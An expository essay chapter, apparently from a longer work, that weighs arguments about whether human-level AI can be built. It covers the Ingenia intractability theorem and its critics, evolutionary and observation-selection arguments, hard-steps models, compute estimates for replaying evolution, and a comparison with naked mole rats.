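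People may be unable to find an intelligent design even though many possible designs would count as intelligent. If inputs can be any length, a typical hash output also has infinitely many inputs that produce it, yet finding even one is hopeless. The difficulty depends on the share of candidates that work. For the widely used hash function SHA-256, roughly one input in 10⁷⁷ gives a chosen output, so finding one by random guessing would take about 10⁷⁷ guesses. Nobody knows what share of possible designs for minds would work.

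The difficulty of finding a design also depends on whether near misses give useful information. Someone opening a lock with 20 dials of ten digits each may need 10²⁰ tries if they learn only whether the whole combination is right. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 200 tries are enough. Finding the input that produced a hash function's output is like opening the lock without clicks, because changing one letter of the input scrambles the whole output. Searching for intelligence seems more like opening the lock with clicks, because intelligence comes in degrees. A programmer can see that a new version of a translation program makes fewer mistakes and keep the change. But this kind of search can still get stuck if small improvements run out far below the human level.

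### The Ingenia theorem

The most ambitious attempt to show that the search is hopeless is a mathematical proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and so that a machine could think in principle. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, and they deny that anyone could build a thinking machine in practice.

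They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with a behaviour *b* that a person might display in it. The examples come from a probability distribution *D*. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many as time allows, they contain no errors, and any learning method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

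Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the subset that is human-like in situation *s*. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. The margin can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number *d*. Suppose that situations are 1,000 bits long (*n* = 1,000), that one of two possible behaviours is human-like, and that *d* is 2. A program that was right 50.0001 per cent of the time would pass. With the same numbers, the learning method would have to succeed only once in a million attempts.

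Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their "Ingenia theorem" states that it is intractable, specifically NP-hard. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. For an input of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish the latter.

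To prove that a problem is NP-hard, mathematicians usually show that a fast way to solve it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, explain this with a parent arranging a difficult schedule and a child colouring a map with three crayons, never using the same colour for neighbouring areas. If the parent can easily translate any scheduling problem into a map, and the coloured map back into a schedule, then a quick way to colour every map would also arrange every schedule quickly. Since scheduling is NP-hard, map colouring must be too.

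For the Ingenia theorem, the problem already known to be hard is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and guarantees that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. A 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this task is intractable.

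Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They would run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one. If that program clearly did better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If it didn't, they could conclude that none exists. Every step is fast, so this would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Dr. Ingenia's method therefore can't exist.

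Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI made in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and will be at best a "decoy". They are arguing against the claim that AGI is inevitable and close. But an intractable problem doesn't become tractable with time, so if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would also be a serious reason to doubt that anyone will *ever* build human-level AI by training it on data about that behaviour.

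### Worst cases and human behaviour

Whether the theorem applies to human behaviour depends on what *D* stands for. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* means different things in the informal statement and the proof. In the statement, *D* describes what people do in different situations. In the proof, it can be any distribution from which a fast program could draw examples, because the method has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The proof therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but not that human behaviour is one of those distributions. Guerzhoy adds that computer scientists already knew that some easily computed functions can't be learned from examples.

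To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they depict. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would equally imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which only requires calculating their average brightness.

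A problem can be NP-hard in general and still include many easy cases. One example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. No known method solves every SAT problem quickly, but a fast method always works if each condition mentions at most two variables. Knowing that SAT is hard in general therefore doesn't show that a particular SAT problem is hard. Guerzhoy argues that, in the same way, the hardness of a general learning problem doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn, because human behaviour is full of structure. Chess players make legal moves, people speak mostly in recognisable sentences, and the scenes they respond to have regularities too.

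*When prediction fails* lists the usual ways of coping with an NP-hard problem: accepting an approximate answer, using rules of thumb without guarantees, or finding that the cases of interest belong to an easy class. Van Rooij and colleagues have a good answer to the first, because their standard of success is already barely above chance, but not to the suggestion that human behaviour belongs to an easy class.

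According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a fast process could generate. This restriction is natural if brains are fast processes, but it still allows behaviour produced by a hash function, which is quick to compute and practically impossible to learn from examples. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything like this.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that the real problem must be harder than Dr. Ingenia's, since real engineers have messy data and need more than slight success. But Dr. Ingenia's task also requires coping with every distribution, which may add far more difficulty than perfect data removes. So, as Guerzhoy says, the result doesn't set a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

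One possible repair to the proof is to argue that people can follow any algorithm, including a hash function, so human behaviour does contain unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is too small. They would need pen and paper, and learning might become much easier if the examples included what they wrote down. Leaving out those steps can make learning impossible, but for uninteresting reasons. For example, no human or machine could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key of the same length without seeing the key, so a machine that failed at this would not fall short of the human level.

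Any successful proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method that make it favour some patterns over others. No method is best on every possible problem, but a method whose assumptions suit the problem can do very well. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, had a structure well suited to natural images. Good assumptions for learning human-level intelligence might exist, though Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find them. He argues only that nobody has proved the problem intractable.

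The theorem also doesn't establish how large *n* has to be before the computation becomes infeasible. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* notes that even NP-hard problems may be manageable when the inputs are small. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that real human situations are large enough to make the computation infeasible, and they explain current AI's apparent success by saying that it looks human-like only in undemanding tests. They even say that existing systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard. That is hard to believe of any chatbot that answers in grammatical English, since a random string of letters is almost never grammatical.

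They also don't think that engineers could get around the theorem by building one ability at a time. If people could quickly build approximate versions of each part of human cognition and quickly join them together, they would have a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out. This matters for AI Impacts' definition, under which the target is a set of systems that together reach the human level. But the argument assumes that the whole is intractable to build, so it is only as strong as the original proof.

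Finally, Dr. Ingenia learns only from examples of behaviour. Someone with a detailed map of a brain, or a good theory of how brains learn, would have more information and would be solving a different problem. The Ingenia theorem is correct about learning arbitrary patterns, but it gives little reason to reject step 3.

### How children and evolution manage it

Children pose a problem for the claim that human behaviour is intractable to learn. They see a limited number of examples of what people do, and within a few years they behave much the same way. The natural explanation is that evolution has given them brains suited to the task, but then evolution must have found those brains somehow.

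Rich and colleagues examined this explanation four years before the Ingenia theorem, which three of them later helped to prove. They considered three popular theories in which evolution gave people minds that need only do easy computations. In one, the mind is a toolbox of simple rules of thumb that suit its surroundings. They proved that finding a good mind of any of these kinds for an arbitrary environment is itself NP-hard. Evolution would have had to do the hard work instead of the brain, and it would be no easier. They add that evolution's randomness doesn't help, because the limits on efficient computation apply to random searches too. According to *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, another paper from the group, having the toolbox evolve along with its environment doesn't help either.

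Since people exist, something must make the problem easier than the proofs suggest. Rich and colleagues speculate that evolution was only part of what produced human minds, and that the world is somehow "friendly" to both cognition and evolution, in that the tasks it presents tend to be solvable. They say this is not yet an explanation.

It is also very close to Guerzhoy's objection. If the world is regular enough for brains to cope with it and for evolution to find brains, human behaviour in that world is not an arbitrary distribution, and a proof about arbitrary distributions doesn't show that engineers will fail. They might still fail for other reasons. Evolution only had to produce animals that survived, not reproduce a behaviour specified in advance, and it had far longer to work than any laboratory. But human existence does show that the limits on efficient computation allow at least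 one process that leads to human-level intelligence.

### Whether makers must understand what they make

Even if a design is within reach, people may first have to learn how the human brain works. Like Moravec, Tooby (2023), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, takes human brains as proof that a machine can think like a human. But he argues that anyone who wants to build such a machine needs to characterise the programs that evolution built into the brain, which he describes as full of powerful tricks and shortcuts.

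The physicist David Deutsch, whose principle implies that a computer could simulate a brain, thinks the main obstacle to AGI is a missing philosophical idea. According to *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online discussion of his essay "Creative Blocks", he considers it hopeless to program AGI by specifying which outputs should follow from which inputs. He also argues that since humans have general intelligence and apes don't, the information needed to achieve it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. One objection in the discussion is that a mother's body might also help to shape her child's brain. Even if Deutsch is right, those differences only account for the step from an ape's brain to a human one, and nobody knows how to build an ape's brain.

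The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that people need much less understanding than this. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he agrees that the brain's workings may be practically impossible to unravel. One of his examples is a cluster of about thirty neurons that helps control a lobster's stomach. Researchers have its complete wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but they still can't fully explain how it works. Its function is simple, though. It produces a rhythm, and Byrnes says he could write a one-line program to do that.

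He concludes from this that if a circuit in the brain does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write their own code to do the same. Brains are useful because they exploit regularities in their surroundings, so he expects the useful part of what they do to make sense in terms of those regularities. A comment below the essay describes an imaginary world in which any sequence of events that had happened once became especially unlikely to happen again. A brain's way of learning would fail badly there, but nobody has to build an AI for such a world.

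Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, which he thinks runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and less confident about the older parts that control instincts. An instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 could have evolved even if there is no simple description of what it computes. He therefore claims that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm. An engineer trying to build human intelligence knows which abilities to aim for, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool, but any detail of the worm's nervous system might be an accident or might matter only once in five generations.

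Many neuroscientists expect it to take centuries to understand the brain. Byrnes thinks they may well be right if they mean explaining every calculation and how neurons carry it out, but he thinks building AGI requires far less understanding. This distinction is sound, and it weakens any argument that AI is impossible simply because the brain is mysterious. His positive case is weaker, because the lobster's rhythm was easy to program only because people already knew how to make rhythms. It is far from certain that they could program whatever the neocortex does when someone invents a tool. Byrnes himself calls his expectation of AGI within a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

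Machine learning may further reduce the need for understanding. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes distinguishes two algorithms involved in training an AI to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm looks at the screen and chooses moves, and an outer one repeatedly edits the inner one so that it tends to play better. Programmers write the outer algorithm and don't have to know how the resulting player works. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues on these grounds that nobody has to understand intelligence to produce it. AI developers have made much of their progress without such understanding, and natural selection had none when it produced humans.

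Natural selection produced intelligence without understanding it, so intelligence doesn't have to come from a maker who understands it. But selection worked on vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and people could rely on a similarly blind search only if they could run it for long enough.

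## What evolution's success says about the difficulty

Many authors think that if a search as blind as natural selection could find human-level intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to find it too. Chalmers gives this evolutionary argument two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI.

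He concludes that people will build AI unless something prevents it, and that they should in principle be able to do so much faster than evolution produced human intelligence.

Chalmers considers the objections that evolution had supernatural help, followed a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He answers by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, because it no longer covers cases where evolution succeeded through a miracle or a freak accident. It also makes the first premise more demanding, because that premise is now true only if evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky, though Chalmers still finds it plausible. But we can't tell how lucky evolution was just from the fact that people exist, and most of the later debate is about whether we can tell from other evidence.

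### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that people tend to run together. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution as a clue to how hard the problem is, whatever method engineers use to solve it:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If so, the task was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it didn't need extraordinary luck.
3. If evolution could do it without such luck, engineers won't find it extremely difficult to build a machine that matches human intelligence.
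4. If engineers don't find this extremely difficult, they will probably manage it before too long.

Therefore, engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom grant the first and last premises. The third needs support from elsewhere, but they add that too much optimism about engineers would make the argument pointless, since anyone who expects programmers to solve even extremely difficult problems doesn't need evolution as evidence.

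In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives a reason to accept the third premise. If a blind search can find something, a search guided by theory and planning should usually find it with less effort, so evolution's success sets an upper limit on the difficulty of producing human-level intelligence. For example, people have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are all hard for evolution. But evolution had far more time and far larger populations, and Shulman accepts that the advantage of intelligent search may vary from problem to problem.

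The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more specific. A genetic algorithm is a program that makes many variants of a candidate solution, keeps those that score best on some test, and then varies those again. This argument shares its first two premises with the other and replaces the rest with a claim about computers:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If so, the task was non-hard for evolution.
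3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough for genetic algorithms to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection carried out in our past.

Therefore, people will be able to produce some of the same results as evolution in this way, including systems with human-level intelligence.

In this version, engineers would need enough computing power and no insight into intelligence. But both versions rely on the premise that intelligence wasn't hard to evolve.

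### Why every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded

Shulman and Bostrom test that premise with two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms can produce intelligence, and small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains, so human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level intelligence develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

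In both scenarios, everyone who studies the history of their own planet finds that evolution succeeded there, because the planets where it failed have nobody to study them. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

Shulman illustrates this with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet where no animal had sonar, so finding it on Earth is some evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. But they couldn't have evolved on a planet where intelligence never did. So the fact that sonar and intelligence both evolved on Earth doesn't show that they are about equally hard.

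### One planet in ten or one in a billion

Suppose a universe has a trillion planets with life, and intelligence arises on either one in ten of them or one in a billion. The first rate gives 100 billion civilisations and the second gives 1,000. Someone considers the two rates equally likely, then learns that intelligence arose on Earth.

The naive way to update treats Earth as a planet picked at random from all those with life. A random planet has a 0.1 chance of producing intelligence on the first hypothesis and a 0.000000001 chance on the second. The probability of the first hypothesis becomes

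0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.000000001) ≈ 0.99999999.

The selection effect undermines this calculation, because nobody picked Earth at random. Under either hypothesis the universe contains civilisations, and every one of them observes that intelligence arose on its planet. The observation is therefore certain under both hypotheses, so each keeps its probability of 50 per cent.

A third way of reasoning, the Self-Indication Assumption, weights each hypothesis by the number of civilisations it predicts. The first hypothesis predicts 100 million times as many, so its probability goes back up to the naive figure.

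| Way of reasoning | Weight for 1 in 10 | Weight for 1 in a billion | Final probability of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth is a random planet with life | 0.1 | 0.000000001 | 99.999999% |
| Observers are certain to exist either way | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Self-Indication Assumption | 100 billion | 1,000 | 99.999999% |

The 50 per cent answer depends on the universe being large. If only 100 planets had life, the chance of any civilisation existing under the second hypothesis would be about one in 10 million, so the existence of even one would be strong evidence for the first hypothesis.

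### Two assumptions about observers

The 50 per cent answer comes from the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample from their reference class, meaning all the observers they ought to count themselves among. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also a reason, other things being equal, to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

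Shulman and Bostrom show how the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption differ by imagining that God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. Someone then learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, she was certain to be there given heads and had a 1 per cent chance given tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. If she also accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, she began by thinking tails 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people. The two adjustments cancel out, so her probability of heads is 50 per cent.

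Critics of the Self-Sampling Assumption usually object that its conclusions depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. In the planet example, the class contained only members of civilisations. If it also contained animals that never build one, belonging to a civilisation would be less surprising where civilisations are common, and the evidence would again favour easy evolution. The assumption also supports the Doomsday Argument, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon because people alive today would otherwise be unusually early members of their species. Several philosophers developed the Self-Indication Assumption to block that argument.

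But the Self-Indication Assumption has strange consequences too. Suppose all the biological evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely as Non-hard Intelligence. Someone who accepted the assumption would still multiply the odds by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in favor of Non-hard Intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom say that such a person should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. It is difficult to believe that biological evidence could matter so little to this question. The assumption would also require anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the world containing infinitely many observers like us to become certain that it does.

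The Self-Indication Assumption may strengthen step 3 of the argument from human existence but weaken step 5. If intelligence is common, something has to explain why astronomers see no sign of it elsewhere. The assumption favours explanations that still allow many civilisations like ours, for example that interstellar travel is impossible or that civilisations almost always destroy themselves before they spread. Shulman and Bostrom think this does not settle the question, because the same assumption also greatly raises the probability that we live in a computer simulation, in which case what astronomers see might not be real.

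The Self-Indication Assumption therefore supports the evolutionary argument almost regardless of the evidence. Anyone suspicious of this needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee we would see.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find it in other lineages. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

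The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Among animals with backbones, the ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without any training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools and have some sense of number.

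In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) question how special human intelligence is. They cite a comparison of many species that found no higher mental ability in humans without precursors in other animals. For instance, wolves, dogs and monkeys can follow another animal's gaze, and crows can solve puzzle boxes.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it was probably not very hard for evolution to get from the first nervous systems to something like a crow. They give several reasons for caution, though. One is that an octopus may behave intelligently because of a design that could never be extended to the human level, just as a chess program plays superbly but can't easily be adapted to anything else.

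The separate lineages also inherited some of the same features from common ancestors. Eyes, a standard example of convergence, may have evolved about 40 times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor of all animals with eyes already had. Nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom. If that required extraordinary luck, or if the common ancestor's neurons happened to be unusually easy to build on, crows and octopuses benefited from the same luck as humans did.

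No other lineage has reached the human level of intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought human intelligence was very improbable because only one of roughly 50 billion species had evolved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that there may be so many possible paths to intelligence that one is likely to succeed even if each is very unlikely to. Shulman and Bostrom, like Mills and colleagues, add that the first species to reach the human level may prevent others from doing so, as humans may have done by driving the Neanderthals to extinction.

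Shulman's slides leave three main possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once simple nervous systems exist. There may be a hard step between animals like crows or monkeys and people. Or early neurons may have been a lucky design. A lucky design would probably be a less serious obstacle for engineers than a hard step between monkeys and people, because engineers can dissect and study neurons, while the hard step would lie in the abilities they most want to reproduce.

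### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligent life took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, which will remain habitable for a total of perhaps five or six billion. The first figure depends on biology and the second mostly on the Sun, so there is no obvious reason for them to be close. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, people would probably have appeared far earlier. Carter thought it unlikely that the usual time happened to match the lifetime of a star. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable, and arises only on the rare planets where evolution is unusually quick.

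In his model, evolution has to pass through several essential steps in order, and some of them are hard. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is against the odds within the allowed time. Suppose there are *n* hard steps, each with the same tiny chance λ of happening in any given year. The chance that all of them happen within *t* years is approximately (λt)ⁿ/n!. Among the few planets where they all happen before the habitable period *T* runs out, the share that finish by time *t* is therefore

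(t/T)ⁿ.

People appeared about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, so *t/T* is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, about 21 per cent (0.8⁷) of successful planets would have finished them as early as Earth did. With 20 steps the figure would be about 1 per cent, and with 100 steps about two in ten billion. The timing is therefore good evidence that evolution did not need dozens or hundreds of hard steps.

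The model also predicts when each step should happen. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives the average time of the *m*th step as *mT/(n + 1)*. The steps tend to be evenly spaced, with a gap of the same average size after the last one. If the gap remaining on Earth is a fifth of the whole period, the best estimate is four hard steps. Carter originally assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about ten billion years, so he expected only one or two hard steps.

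This helps the evolutionary argument because it implies that few hard steps are likely to have occurred recently. In a model with five hard steps, the last being human intelligence, the other four are equally likely to fall anywhere in the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor is about 4 × 6/4,500, or 0.5 per cent. So at most one hard step probably separates an ape-like brain from a human one.

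But the calculation can't show how hard that step was. The rate λ drops out of the formula, so a step that usually takes ten billion years and one that usually takes 10¹⁰⁰ years leave the same record. To illustrate this, the economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about the people who succeed, the hardest locks all appear to take about the same time. Shulman and Bostrom note that even a lock that takes a million years to pick on average would seem to take 0.2 or 0.3 hours. The evidence therefore fits a single step of almost any difficulty, even if that step was the one from apes to people.

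The model can also fail to account for dead ends. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first kind to appear takes over and can seldom develop into anything like a human brain. Then intelligence would be very rare, yet the history of the planets that produced it would look normal. Shulman and Bostrom mention that engineers might reach similar dead ends, though people are better than evolution at starting again with a different approach.

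### Whether there were any hard steps

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) tries to estimate how long four evolutionary transitions usually take: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells), sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. For each transition, it begins with a prior that gives every order of magnitude of time the same weight, starting from about five minutes, roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium needs to divide. It then updates on the dates of the transitions and corrects for the fact that only planets where all four had happened could have observers.

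Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the expected times for the evolutionary transitions probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. However, the fossil dates can't distinguish long expected times from immensely long ones, as Hanson's locks show. The probability assigned to the immensely long times therefore depends on how far the researchers choose to extend the prior, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to set the upper limit without controversy.

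They do offer a reason to take very long times seriously. If a transition needs *N* separate two-way choices to come out right together, the chance of getting them all right at random is 2⁻ᴺ, or about one in 10³⁰ for 100 choices. Human language might be like this if it depended on many genetic variants, each useless without the rest. Other researchers think that natural selection favoured language gradually, as it did the eye, in which case the useful variants could have accumulated one at a time. The disagreement is again about whether partial progress was useful.

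Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Researchers regard these as improbable mainly because each appears to have happened only once, which Mills and colleagues argue may be misleading.

Some innovations may have happened several times and left only one surviving lineage. Plants and algae get their ability to photosynthesise from bacteria that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. Many biologists thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired photosynthetic bacteria separately, about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know that it had happened twice. Other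 innovations may have happened only once because the first organisms to have them took the space and resources that later ones would have needed.

Mills and colleagues attribute the long wait for humans to conditions on Earth. Animals and complex cells may have been impossible until the planet's surface had changed enough, for example by gaining oxygen, and may have evolved fairly predictably after that. They offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved that model.

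Watson argues for fewer hard steps. He agrees that there were long delays while the planet changed. About half a billion years passed between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and an atmosphere with much oxygen in it, and more than a billion between the first eukaryotes and large animals. He subtracts these delays because they weren't spent waiting for an improbable step to happen, and the model then gives only two or three hard steps. He finds oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of eukaryotes the most plausible candidates.

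This debate matters less for AI than for the search for aliens, because engineers already have computers and a power supply and don't have to invent cells, photosynthesis or sex. Even if Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right that intelligent life is extremely rare, human-level AI could be easy to build, provided the hard part was making complex cells. If Mills and colleagues are right, a lack of oxygen held evolution up for much of its four billion years, and that delay doesn't show how hard it is to design a mind. Only a hard step in the evolution of brains would count against step 3, and the evidence allows one such step but doesn't require any.

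### How much computing evolution did

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on having a computer fast enough to repeat evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation this would take by counting neurons, assuming that a genetic algorithm would have to run each candidate's brain to see how well it performed. They estimate that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. They multiply this by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, since there were fewer than ten million of them before farming.

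Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so the program would have to simulate 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years. To finish in one year, it would have to run a billion times faster than real time. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations with a simple model and about a million with a realistic one. More detailed models take up to 10¹⁰ operations, while more abstract ones could take as few as one. Shulman and Bostrom put the total at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The low end seems to be a mistake, because their inputs give 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1, or 10³⁴.

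A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so their published range equals 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could do 10¹⁶ operations a second, and they calculated that even another century of growth at the recent rate would not provide enough computing power.

These figures are for a very wasteful search. Much of evolution went into things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Intelligence also uses energy and delays maturity, so natural selection often worked against it. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, and could test a candidate on a few well-chosen problems instead of simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody has a good basis for choosing between these.

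A program could also need extra computation to simulate a realistic environment, which evolution already had. Simulating every particle would be infeasible, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a perfect copy of nature is the best environment for evolving intelligence. Overall, they doubt that the computation needed could be reduced enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

### A comparison with AI training

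AI developers have since used a different method, which takes far less computing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, gives details of how the company trains its Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Estimates for evolution range from three trillion to 3 × 10²⁵ times that number.

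The gap shows that people don't have to repeat evolution's search to produce systems with a wide range of intellectual abilities. The enormous amount of computation needed to simulate evolution is therefore a good objection to that method but a poor objection to step 3. The gap also makes the larger reductions that Shulman and Bostrom considered seem less far-fetched. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would bring even their highest estimate down to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about three times Kaplan's figure.

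The estimate for evolution includes every failed experiment, while a figure for training a model leaves out the years of research and the abandoned designs that came before it. This is one reason not to conclude from the two numbers that engineers search for intelligence trillions of times more efficiently than evolution did.

More importantly, Claude and similar models begin training by learning to predict human writing. The people who wrote it had brains that evolution had already produced, and they had learned from thousands of years of other people's discoveries. The models therefore start with the results of an earlier search, and the 10²⁶ operations don't include the computation that search required. Similarly, a student who learns calculus in a year couldn't necessarily have invented it in a year.

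This is not an objection to step 3, because engineers have all that writing and can use it. But it means the low cost of training is evidence about how hard it is to build intelligence in a world that already contains intelligent people, and much weaker evidence about how hard it was to produce the first time.

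## The comparison with naked mole rats and other species

The emulation and evolutionary arguments both depend on the people building AI having laboratories, computers and centuries of science. The short argument has no such premise. If human intelligence were enough on its own, the same reasoning would imply that every species with a brain will eventually build a machine as intelligent as itself.

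Naked mole rats have mole-rat-level intelligence, but they will almost certainly never build an artificial mole rat. A species' intelligence therefore doesn't by itself imply that the species will eventually build AI at its own level, so the argument that humanity will do this needs another premise.

Steps 1 and 2 hold for mole rats as well as for people. A mole rat's brain is physical, and a machine could presumably do what it does. The argument fails at step 3, because mole rats can't find or make such a machine. The comparison shows that a species can have a certain level of intelligence without being able to build a machine that matches it, but it doesn't count against the possibility of human-level AI.

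*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a common assumption that all intelligences can be ranked on a single line, with humans as an important benchmark. The mole rat test case doesn't depend on that ranking, because an artificial mole rat would only have to do about as well as real ones at the things they do, such as finding their way through dark tunnels by touch.

### What naked mole rats can do

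Naked mole rats do some clever things, which makes the comparison more interesting. Colonies average 40 to 80 animals, according to Plazi's *Heterocephalus glaber, Ruppell, 1842*, and their burrows can be up to three kilometres long. One female, the queen, usually does all the breeding with one or a few males, while the others dig, look for food, defend the burrow and help with the young. Mole rats bring food back to the nest and store it, and according to the Encyclopedia of Life, they live on these stores when the soil is too wet to dig. The captive colonies in *Pup Recruitment in a Eusocial Mammal* lived in plastic boxes joined by tunnels, and chose which boxes to use as nests, toilets and food stores.

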